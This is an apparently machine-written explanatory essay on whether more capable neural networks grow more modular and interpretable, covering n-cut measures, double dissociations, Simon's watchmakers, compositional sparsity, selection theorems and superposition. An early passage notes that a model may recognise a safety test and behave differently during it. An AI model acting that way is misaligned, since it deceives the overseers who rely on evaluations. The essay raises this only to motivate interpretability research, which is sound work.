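# Do more capable neural networks become more modular and easier to understand?

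## What it means for a network to be modular or legible

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers train the network by running it on many examples and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Training rewards good answers but not an orderly internal structure, and nobody can explain in much detail how large networks produce their answers. Researchers disagree about whether networks develop separate parts with recognisable functions as they improve, or whether those functions blend together. This is partly because researchers mean different things by "modular" and "understandable".

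*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, and that a model may recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. Checking what an AI system is doing therefore involves inspecting its computations as well as its answers. This inspection will get easier over time if more capable networks divide into parts that people can understand, but inspectors will fall further behind with each new model if the networks become more entangled.

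### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron, in this setting, is a small sum. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, which in many networks turns negative totals into zero:

$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ are fixed after training, while the neuron's activation $a$ depends on the input. A weight of zero is equivalent to having no connection. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer feeding into the next. The simplest such network is called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

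Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. Developers define a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples. They calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many steps, the network gives good answers. Nothing in the rule refers to what any neuron is for, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between two arrangements of weights that score equally well on it.

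Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and predicts the token that comes next. The list at each position is the residual stream. It works as a running total, which every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

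$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its contribution. The attention part consists of several attention heads side by side, and each head carries information from one position to another, so that a pronoun can pick up a name from the previous sentence. The MLP block works on one position at a time, and much of the model's recall of facts seems to happen there. A whole head or a whole MLP block counts as a component. In a large model a single block can hold tens of thousands of neurons.

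### Features, circuits and how researchers find them

The activations of a thousand neurons at any moment form a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a specific combination of increases and decreases in the neurons' activations, and a set of directions spans a subspace. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. For example, language models have a direction for refusing a request, and researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse by adding or subtracting that direction in the residual stream.

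Single neurons are often harder to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three features can share two neurons if their directions point 120 degrees apart, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

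To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few entries from a large dictionary. Given activations $h$, an encoder produces a list of dictionary entries $z$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations from it, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

so that the reconstruction is close while few entries are active at once. One entry might light up only on text about bridges.

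A circuit is a subset of the network's components that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The best-known example, the induction circuit, consists of two attention heads. One records at each token which token came before it, and the other uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers test whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network's activity to see how the behaviour changes. Setting neurons to zero is crude because a neuron may rarely be zero in normal use. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead substitute activations from a slightly different problem. While the model works on 86 + 15, they give the chosen neurons the values those neurons would have had for 86 + 16 and check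 whether the answer changes.

### One network, two functions

A made-up network with two jobs can serve as an example. It receives two numbers to add, $x$ and $y$, and the amounts of red and blue light in a picture, $r$ and $b$. It should output the sum, $s = x + y$, and the colour, $c = r - b$, which is positive for reddish pictures and negative for bluish ones. Two neurons connect the inputs to the outputs, and here they only add and subtract, without the cut-off at zero. Two ways of wiring this network give exactly the same answers.

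| | Separate halves | Spread over both neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 carries | $s$ | $s + c$ |
| Neuron 2 carries | $c$ | $s - c$ |
| Sum output | neuron 1 | half of (neuron 1 + neuron 2) |
| Colour output | neuron 2 | half of (neuron 1 − neuron 2) |
| Connections in use | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Structural modularity is a matter of wiring alone: connections fall into groups that are dense inside and sparse between. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure it with the normalised cut, or n-cut. They divide the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, work out for each group what share of its neurons' total connection weight leads outside, and add up the shares:

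$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

A low score means the network divides cleanly. The network with separate halves scores 0, while the spread-out network scores at least 1 however it is split in two. If its two neurons go into different groups, half of the connection weight runs between the groups. If they stay together, the other group holds only inputs and outputs, which have no connections among themselves, so all of that group's connection weight leads outside it. Another common measure, $Q$, compares the connections inside groups with those expected from random wiring. For two equal groups, it ranges from 0 to ½.

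Functional modularity concerns what happens when part of a network is damaged. The classic test, from the study of brain injury, is whether removing part A harms one function and spares another, while removing part B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case of this double dissociation, in which patients with damage to Broca's area lose speech production and patients with damage to Wernicke's area lose comprehension. The halved network passes the test because silencing neuron 1 removes the sum but leaves the colour right, and silencing neuron 2 does the opposite. In the spread-out network, silencing either neuron spoils both answers.

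The two functions are still separable, though. The average of the two neurons is $s$. Subtracting it from both leaves $c$ and $-c$, so the sum output falls to zero while the colour output stays exactly right. Replacing both neurons with their average removes the colour and preserves the sum. This is a perfect double dissociation between directions rather than neurons. On these grounds, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a computation can be modular even when no neuron is specialised.

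A network can therefore be modular in function without being modular in wiring, and the reverse also happens. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes a network made of two dense halves. Each half received its own handwritten digit and, to do the task, needed only one fact from the other half, whether its digit was odd or even. The modularity of this wiring is $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist. At $Q = 0.35$, where $p$ is about 18 per cent, the halves could show little or no specialisation in their own digits. Two of the three measures of specialisation stayed low until $Q$ passed 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. This is a reason for caution when inferring separate functions from a wiring diagram.

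Double dissociations can mislead as well. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network from 1995 that read both concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on one set of connections, while abstract words relied more on another. Damage to either set hurt one class of word more than the other, though neither class had its own module. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* produces apparent dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, as extreme cases of ordinary random variation. Repeating an ablation over many tasks guards against these chance dissociations. Uneven reliance on shared connections is a less likely explanation when the damage leaves the spared function almost untouched.

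For large models, researchers often compare sets of important neurons before they ablate anything. Han and colleagues score each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the right answer, keep the top 0.1 per cent for each task, and compute the Jaccard overlap between two tasks, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 2,000 neurons that share 500 have an overlap of 500/3,500, or 14 per cent. Sets of that size drawn at random from two million neurons would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. In the invented network, the overlap is 0 for the halved design and 1 for the spread-out one. Because the measure only counts neurons, it cannot detect when functions share neurons but use different directions.

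Legibility is the degree to which a person can correctly state what a part of the network does, and it is distinct from modularity. A larger adding half, with three hundred neurons, could be completely sealed off from the colour half and still add by a patchwork of memorised cases that nobody can describe. The spread-out design is legible to anyone who has worked out that the sum lies in the average of its neurons. Some definitions combine modularity and legibility. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, call a network locally specialised to the extent that its parts perform comprehensible sub-tasks. Since no program can test for comprehension directly, they measure how much performance drops without a group of neurons (importance) and how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features (coherence). A group can score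 well on both measures even if every description a person offers of it is wrong.

### Capability pressure and structural pressure

Neither design makes any errors, so a training process that minimized only error would not favor one over the other. If it also penalized each connection, it would favor the halved design, which has six connections instead of twelve.

Capability pressure is anything in training or selection that rewards better performance, such as lower error or success on harder or more varied tasks. Structural pressure is a penalty or constraint on the network's form, regardless of its effect on performance. Which form it favours depends on the details of the penalty. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights also favours the design split into halves. The more common penalty, on the squares of the weights, does not, because both designs incur the same penalty once their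 weights are scaled to minimize it.

If an experiment rewards a network both for performing well and for using few neurons, we cannot tell which pressure produced the modules. Brains evolved under both pressures, since they use roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy and giving each task its own small set of neurons saves some of it. Han and colleagues study language models for this reason, because a language model's loss does not penalise the number of active neurons. The separation is imperfect, since developers commonly add weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. Size can also confound a comparison, because more capable models are often larger, and any change in their internal structure may come from the added size.

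Much work on small networks deliberately applies structural pressure. Filan and colleagues prune many of their networks, deleting up to 90 per cent of the weights, because pressure to limit connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things. In their earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they trained some networks on images of random pixels with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. Accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and before pruning the n-cut stayed at the level of untrained networks. Gradient descent alone therefore does not produce clusters. Other networks memorised a smaller set of 3,000 random images. These became more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves, but only after pruning, so in that experiment clustering required both learning and structural pressure.

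Researchers disagree about whether networks become more modular and legible as they become more capable. One view is that structure comes with capability. Han and colleagues reason that predicting the next word of a detective novel can require grammar, deduction, physics and guesses about motive at once, and that a network that mixed these computations would suffer interference in both using and learning them. Chris Olah has suggested that legibility falls, recovers and then falls again as models grow stronger. The opposing view is that capability favours entanglement. Barez and colleagues note that, without constraints, gradient descent can pack far more features into a network than it has neurons. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that ordinary training splits single concepts into redundant pieces while unrelated concepts interfere with each other. A third view is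 that the outcome depends on the data and the training. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that their modules specialised only when the features of the environment were separable, and did so most readily when neurons and connections were scarce. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), the granularity of a language model's training data determines whether a domain acquires its own neurons.

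## Arguments that solvable problems require structured solutions

The main theoretical reason to expect modules inside capable networks is that networks have a limited number of neurons and training steps. A hard problem usually has too many candidate solutions to search one by one, and a solution in which everything depends on everything else can be too large to store. A network that solves such a problem must therefore be using some structure in it. People who accept this argument still disagree about whether that structure reappears inside the network as modules and, if it does, whether anyone would recognise them.

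### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds one part at a time, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch. He must complete 111 small assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

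Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through a whole watch about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes a ten-piece assembly nine times in ten. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Simon multiplies the three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes:

$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}} \approx \frac{1}{111}\times 20\times 20{,}000 \approx 3{,}600$$

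Simon rounds this to 4,000. The estimate is rough. Counting every step, including those in successful assemblies, gives Tempus about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio closer to 2,000. The ratio also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Simon's point was that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and he did not rely on the exact figure.

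Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500. The safe is a better comparison for neural networks than the watches. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and nothing falls apart when training pauses, but training does go faster when getting one piece of a solution right lowers the loss by itself.

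Simon called the resulting systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours all the cubicles in a room have the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building is uniform. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by the overall temperature of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough. Near-decomposability therefore combines structural modularity with a prediction about how the system behaves.

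### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators have developed a more exact argument for neural networks. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of $d$ inputs compositionally sparse if one can build it out of simpler functions that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs. The number of simpler functions may grow only as a polynomial in $d$, such as $d^2$, and not exponentially. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give an example with eight inputs:

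$$f = G\big(E(A(x_1,x_2),\,B(x_3,x_4)),\;F(C(x_5,x_6),\,D(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

Here seven functions of two inputs each do all the work, arranged like the matches in a knockout tournament.

The tournament structure saves parameters because each match handles only two inputs, rather than all eight at once. Describing an arbitrary function of one input to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ sample points. With $d$ inputs, it takes a grid of about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ points. This rapid growth with $d$ is called the curse of dimensionality. A shallow network, which has a single hidden layer, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters if all we know about the function is that it is smooth. A deep network that mirrors the tournament needs a two-dimensional grid for each match, or $\varepsilon^{-2}$ parameters, and about $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ altogether.

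| Inputs $d$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Shallow network, $\varepsilon^{-d}$ | Deep network matching the graph, $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 100 million | 800 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 10 million billion | 80,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 billion billion | 2,000 |

These growth rates omit constants, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful. Smoothness also matters, because the theorems of Poggio and colleagues divide both exponents by $m$, the number of continuous derivatives the function has. For eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and $m = 4$, the counts fall to about 100 for the shallow network and 25 for the deep one, which removes most of the deep network's advantage. The shallow figure is also a worst case. Adding eight numbers fits the tournament pattern, but a shallow network can do it with a single weighted sum.

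Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, where "efficiently" means that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, sets out the construction. It starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. A cell's next symbol depends only on its current symbol, its neighbours' symbols and the machine's current state. The construction lays out the tape after every step, one row below another, and joins each cell to the cells above that determine it. A run of 1,000 steps touches at most about 1,000 cells, so the diagram has about a million entries. Each entry can be computed by its own small cluster of logic gates with at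 most three inputs per gate.

A few neurons can then replace each gate. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and a constant of −1 acts as an AND gate. Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it outputs $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The same method works for real-valued functions once they are rounded to a chosen precision. So any task that a practical program can solve can also be solved by a deep, sparsely connected network, although a network of polynomial size can still be very large.

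### Modular environments and modular systems

Another argument is that the process that selects a solution may favour modular ones. In the LessWrong post *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for general results about which internal designs a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. Such processes include natural selection, network training and competition between firms. He applied the idea to modularity in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). Organisms are modular at many scales, and in some evolutionary simulations modules appeared when the goals varied in a modular way. He inferred that modularity comes from having to keep working while parts of the environment change.

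The network with two jobs from the previous section shows why this might happen. Suppose the colour rule changes from $r - b$ to $r - 2b$. In the halved design, one weight has to change, and the sum is unaffected. In the spread-out design, the weight on $b$ has to change in both neurons. Changing it only in neuron 1 moves the colour output halfway to the new rule, but also shifts the sum by $b/2$. The halved design would therefore be much easier to adapt in a population that evolves by single mutations. Gradient descent can change both weights in the same step, so the argument is weaker for neural networks than for animals.

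Wentworth's second argument is that selection finds broad optima, where small changes to the parameters do little harm, and that modular systems have broad optima. If a subsystem has many internal parameters and communicates with the rest through a narrow interface, many internal changes will leave the interface as it was. He also offers a formula. For performance $f$ and two parameters, he measures the breadth of a peak by the determinant

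$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_1^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_2^2} - \left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\right)^2$$

The last term measures how strongly the two parameters interact, and Wentworth concludes that the peak is broadest when they interact little. The formula implies the opposite, because a larger determinant means a narrower peak. If both curvatures have size 1, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.9 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.19 and more than doubles the area of near-optimal settings, since a change in one parameter can now offset a change in the other. His conclusion holds if only the steepest direction matters, because the same increase in interaction raises the curvature there from 1 to 1.9. Wentworth called these arguments hand-wavy, and he knew of no general theorem for modularity at the time. Charlie Steiner, replying to the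 post, also doubted the biology. He thought modular body plans exist so that a small mutation can make a big and useful change, such as adding a body segment, which is nearly the opposite of insensitivity to mutations.

Aran Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved several selection theorems, including one about what he calls informational modularity. His agent sees a history of observations and bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Suppose two histories leave the agent with the same memory, although the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other. The agent has to bet the same way both times, so it will do badly on at least one of them. Now let the tests fall into separate blocks,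 with block $i$ making up a share $p_i$ of them. If the average regret is $\delta$, the rate $q_i$ at which the agent's memory confuses histories that block $i$ requires it to tell apart satisfies

$$q_i \le \frac{2\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For a block that makes up a tenth of the tests, with $\gamma = 0.25$ and a regret of 0.001, the rate is at most 3 per cent. With a regret of 0.01, the limit is 30 per cent, so it is much tighter for competent agents than for mediocre ones.

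This does link capability to internal organisation, but it concerns what the memory contains, not where the contents are stored. Both designs of the two-job network would pass, since one can recover $s$ and $c$ exactly from $s + c$ and $s - c$. Nayebi also proves that two sufficiently good agents, tested on the same tasks and storing nothing superfluous, must have the same memory up to a reversible recoding, which is how the two designs are related. He expects modular specialisation to emerge in capable AI systems, but his theorems are equally compatible with its absence.

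### Whether training finds the structured solution

The approximation theorems show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never find them. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern encryption requires. If that assumption holds, no efficient method can learn every small logic circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs, however the learner represents what it has learned. A compositionally sparse function may therefore have a short description but still take too much computation to learn.

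A function can be hard to learn by gradual improvement even when a small network can compute it. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of ten of them. A small network can compute this product, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs from 100. The product of nine of the right inputs predicts the target no better than a coin toss, so a learner gets no feedback for being nearly right. A staircase function, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, does provide feedback along the way, because the loss falls when the learner picks up $x_1$ and falls again when it adds $x_2$. Danhofer and colleagues report that specialised deep networks, trained one layer at a time, can learn functions of this kind in polynomial time.

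Defenders reply that real problems tend to have intermediate steps that can be learned separately, rather than giving no feedback until the whole solution is right. Danhofer and colleagues point out that deep networks do learn many high-dimensional tasks, which would be surprising if the worst case were typical. They also show that a learner can master any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each of the simple functions in one decomposition. Ordinary text often supplies such examples, because people write down their intermediate steps. They conjecture that chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, helps for the same reason. As evidence that models also use intermediate steps internally, they cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation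 of Texas before answering Austin.

This is a fair reply to the claim that structured solutions are unlearnable, but it does not establish that networks usually learn them, which Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question. There is evidence that gradient descent identifies, in the first layer, which inputs matter. It is unknown whether gradient descent also recovers the simple functions in deeper layers, or whether that requires structural pressure from a sparsity penalty or a suitable architecture. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, cannot settle this because their designers restrict each neuron to a small patch of the image before training.

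Success on a high-dimensional task also doesn't prove that a network found a compositional solution, because other kinds of structure can also avoid the curse of dimensionality. The data may lie near a low-dimensional surface, or the answer may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. A network could exploit either without dividing its work into parts.

### Whether a sparse computation has separate modules

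The theorem about computable functions covers tangled programs as well as tidy ones. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, is quick to compute, so it has a sparse graph of gates. But its designers arrange the steps so that every bit of the fingerprint depends on every bit of the file, and no region of the circuit handles a separate part of the job. Modularity is a much stronger condition than sparsity because it requires the connections to fall into groups, rather than only limiting how many inputs each gate has.

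The trained network may not even be sparse. Poggio and colleagues note that a deep network can match the theorem's performance as long as its connections include the function's graph. A fully connected network with enough layers meets this condition, and the theorem does not require the surplus weights to become zero.

Many functions also have more than one sparse graph. Poggio's example of a function that favours depth is the product of eight numbers, which he computes by multiplying pairs, then pairs of pairs. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, there are 135,135 ways to multiply the numbers two at a time. Danhofer and colleagues say that nobody knows which decomposition a network will learn, or why. A network could also blend several, and this would not show in its output.

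Simon's observation that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, while systems in which every variable affects every other about equally are rare, offers some support for this argument. But he allowed an exception for parts that interact strongly with almost everything else. In an economy, most industries deal mainly with a few others, while consumer spending has strong links to almost all of them. A transformer's residual stream is a similar shared part, since every layer uses it. Defenders of the argument can still say that the computations using the stream are functionally separate, but testing that claim requires ablation experiments.

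### Whether people can name the modules

Each part in Poggio's construction is easy to understand, but understanding the parts helps very little in understanding the whole. Anyone can learn what an AND gate does, but someone who knows that a gate combines two symbols at step 412 of a calculation still doesn't know what the calculation is for, and a million such descriptions wouldn't explain it. People can follow a large network only if its parts correspond to concepts they already have.

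Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself divides into things like cars, pencils and people, and that very different learners will end up using the same divisions. If a network's modules reflect its environment, and people share that environment, people should be able to recognise the modules. Nayebi's result on matching memories gives this some support, although a reversible recoding can turn a familiar concept into an unfamiliar mixture. The result also applies only to agents that face the same tests, and a model trained to predict text from every field of knowledge faces many tests that no single person does.

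Simon was more cautious than many who cite him. Near-decomposability makes a system easier to describe because we can ignore most of the detail in how its parts interact. He added that if complex systems without this property exist, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical or it looks hierarchical because we overlook the rest. Researchers who study neural networks have the same difficulty, since they can only report the modules their methods can find.

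In the discussion of *Selection Theorems*, Steiner argued that if developers specify human-readable parts for a model and then train the whole for accuracy, a powerful enough learner will bypass those parts and simulate the world in some accurate but unreadable way. His example was an idealised learner with unlimited computing power. Simon's and Poggio's arguments do not apply to such a learner, because both depend on resources being scarce. Resources are also less scarce for a larger model trained on the same tasks, and only harder tasks would make them scarce again.

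## Arguments that efficient networks overlap their functions

Scarce resources can also favour overlap. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and there are 50,000 features that would each improve its answers a little. The network could give a neuron to each of the 1,000 most useful features and ignore the rest. Or it could represent all 50,000 by letting many features share each neuron, though this would cause some confusion between them. If that confusion raises the loss less than leaving out 49,000 features would, capability pressure favours overlap.

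### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to reconstruct the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU is the usual cut-off at zero, and column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the $m$-dimensional space. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features also differ in importance, $I_i$, which determines how much an error in each one adds to the loss:

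$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

The network, which had two dimensions for five features, represented more of the features when they were rarer. When all five were always present, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

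Rarity matters because overlapping features do most harm when they occur together. Two or more of the five are present on 26 per cent of inputs at the 80 per cent setting, but on only 8 per cent at the 90 per cent setting. When a single feature is present, with a value of 1, the loss summed over all the features that it could be is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

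The left-hand sum is the loss from failing to represent features. The right-hand sum is the loss from interference, where feature $i$ makes feature $j$ seem present because their directions overlap. If the two directions point away from each other, the false reading is negative and ReLU removes it. A negative $b_j$ also removes small positive false readings, though it weakens genuine readings. Without ReLU, negative overlaps add as much to the loss as positive ones, and the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

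*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, works through a smaller case. Two on/off features, each present with probability $p$, share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first is present, a negative $h$ means that the second is, and zero means that neither is. The network errs only when both are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead uses the number only for $f_1$ and always reports $f_2$ as absent, the error is $p$. For features present 1 per cent of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, or below one third if the network guesses the average value of the feature it ignores.

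Capability pressure favours sharing dimensions only for some features. In a related model that Shi and colleagues describe, the most important features get dimensions of their own, the least important get none, and those in between can share. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare extremes, and sharing helps in this model only if the feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. An on/off feature has a kurtosis of about 98 if it is present 1 per cent of the time and 1 if it is present half the time.

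Overlap can also make a network easier to attack, which ordinary training may not penalise. Elhage and colleagues found that when superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. Such a change can activate many overlapping features slightly, so their false readings add up instead of cancelling. In another toy experiment in the survey, attacks stopped working when the network was wide enough to give every class its own perpendicular direction. Training that rewards resistance to attack might therefore favour separation, but the evidence from larger networks is mixed.

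### Why large spaces have room for overlap

A language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions rather than two, and random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one of two random directions of length 1 lies along the first axis. Their overlap is then the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/1,000. The typical overlap is therefore $\sqrt{1/1000}$, or about 0.03, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. Only about one pair in 600 overlaps by more than 0.1.

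These small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. If ten other features are present at full strength, their false readings have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a typical total of $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$. With 100 present the total is about 0.3, and with 1,000 it is as large as a genuine signal. Interference therefore limits how many features can be present at once, rather than how many the network can represent. By the measure used in the LessWrong post *how much superposition is there*, a billion directions in 2,048 dimensions interfere about as much as 16,000 do in 768.

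When features greatly outnumber dimensions, arranging their directions carefully gives hardly less average overlap than placing them at random. A lower bound in the survey implies that the best arrangement of 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions has an average squared overlap only 2 per cent below that of random directions. Training can still do better than random placement in practice by giving the largest overlaps to features that rarely occur together.

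### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to store its inputs and return them. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, and sharing is less efficient for that. The number of on/off features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$, provided that few are present at once. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that gives a far lower limit for computing outputs of the form "feature A and feature B are both present". A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any chosen list of such outputs can handle at most about $m^2/\log m$ of them. Ignoring constants, that is on the order of 100,000 outputs for a width of 1,000, so sharing may still be very useful.

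Training does not always find shared computations even when they are possible. In an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also in the survey, a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 rare features. Trained on squared error, it learned to do this for only half of them. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned to do it for all 100. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. An earlier version of the task had seemed to show sharing under squared error, but the apparent advantage disappeared when other researchers removed an accidental mixing of the features from the target.

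Both losses reward only accuracy, yet they led to very different internal structures. Pressure towards capability is therefore not enough to predict which structure training will favour. Neither result carries over directly to language models, which use a different loss based on the probability they assign to the correct token.

### Superposition and scaling laws

If overlap is an efficient use of space in real language models, it should affect how quickly they improve with size. Their loss falls along a smooth curve as they grow, a pattern called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes part of that curve to interference between features and compares two regimes of a toy model.

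Under weak superposition, the network represents only the $m$ most frequent features, without interference, and its loss comes from the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the omitted features have a combined frequency roughly proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Doubling the width would then cut the loss by 13 per cent if $\alpha$ is 1.2 and by half if $\alpha$ is 2, so the benefit depends heavily on the data.

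Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between features averages $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, so the loss is proportional to $1/m$ and doubling the width halves it. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, although the exponent changes if frequencies fall off steeply enough.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with publicly available weights. The loss fell with width as a power law, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that strong superposition implies. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss. Under weak superposition the loss would fall much more slowly, because token frequencies in the data had an exponent near 1. The measured rate is therefore some evidence for overlap, if tokens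 are the right features to count.

Shi and colleagues object that the evidence comes from only one part of the network. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured directions in the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every next token, but did not measure the intermediate layers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000 cannot make all its token directions in the head perpendicular to one another, whatever its other layers do. The fit therefore supports an account of the head but does not show how the rest of the network reduces loss.

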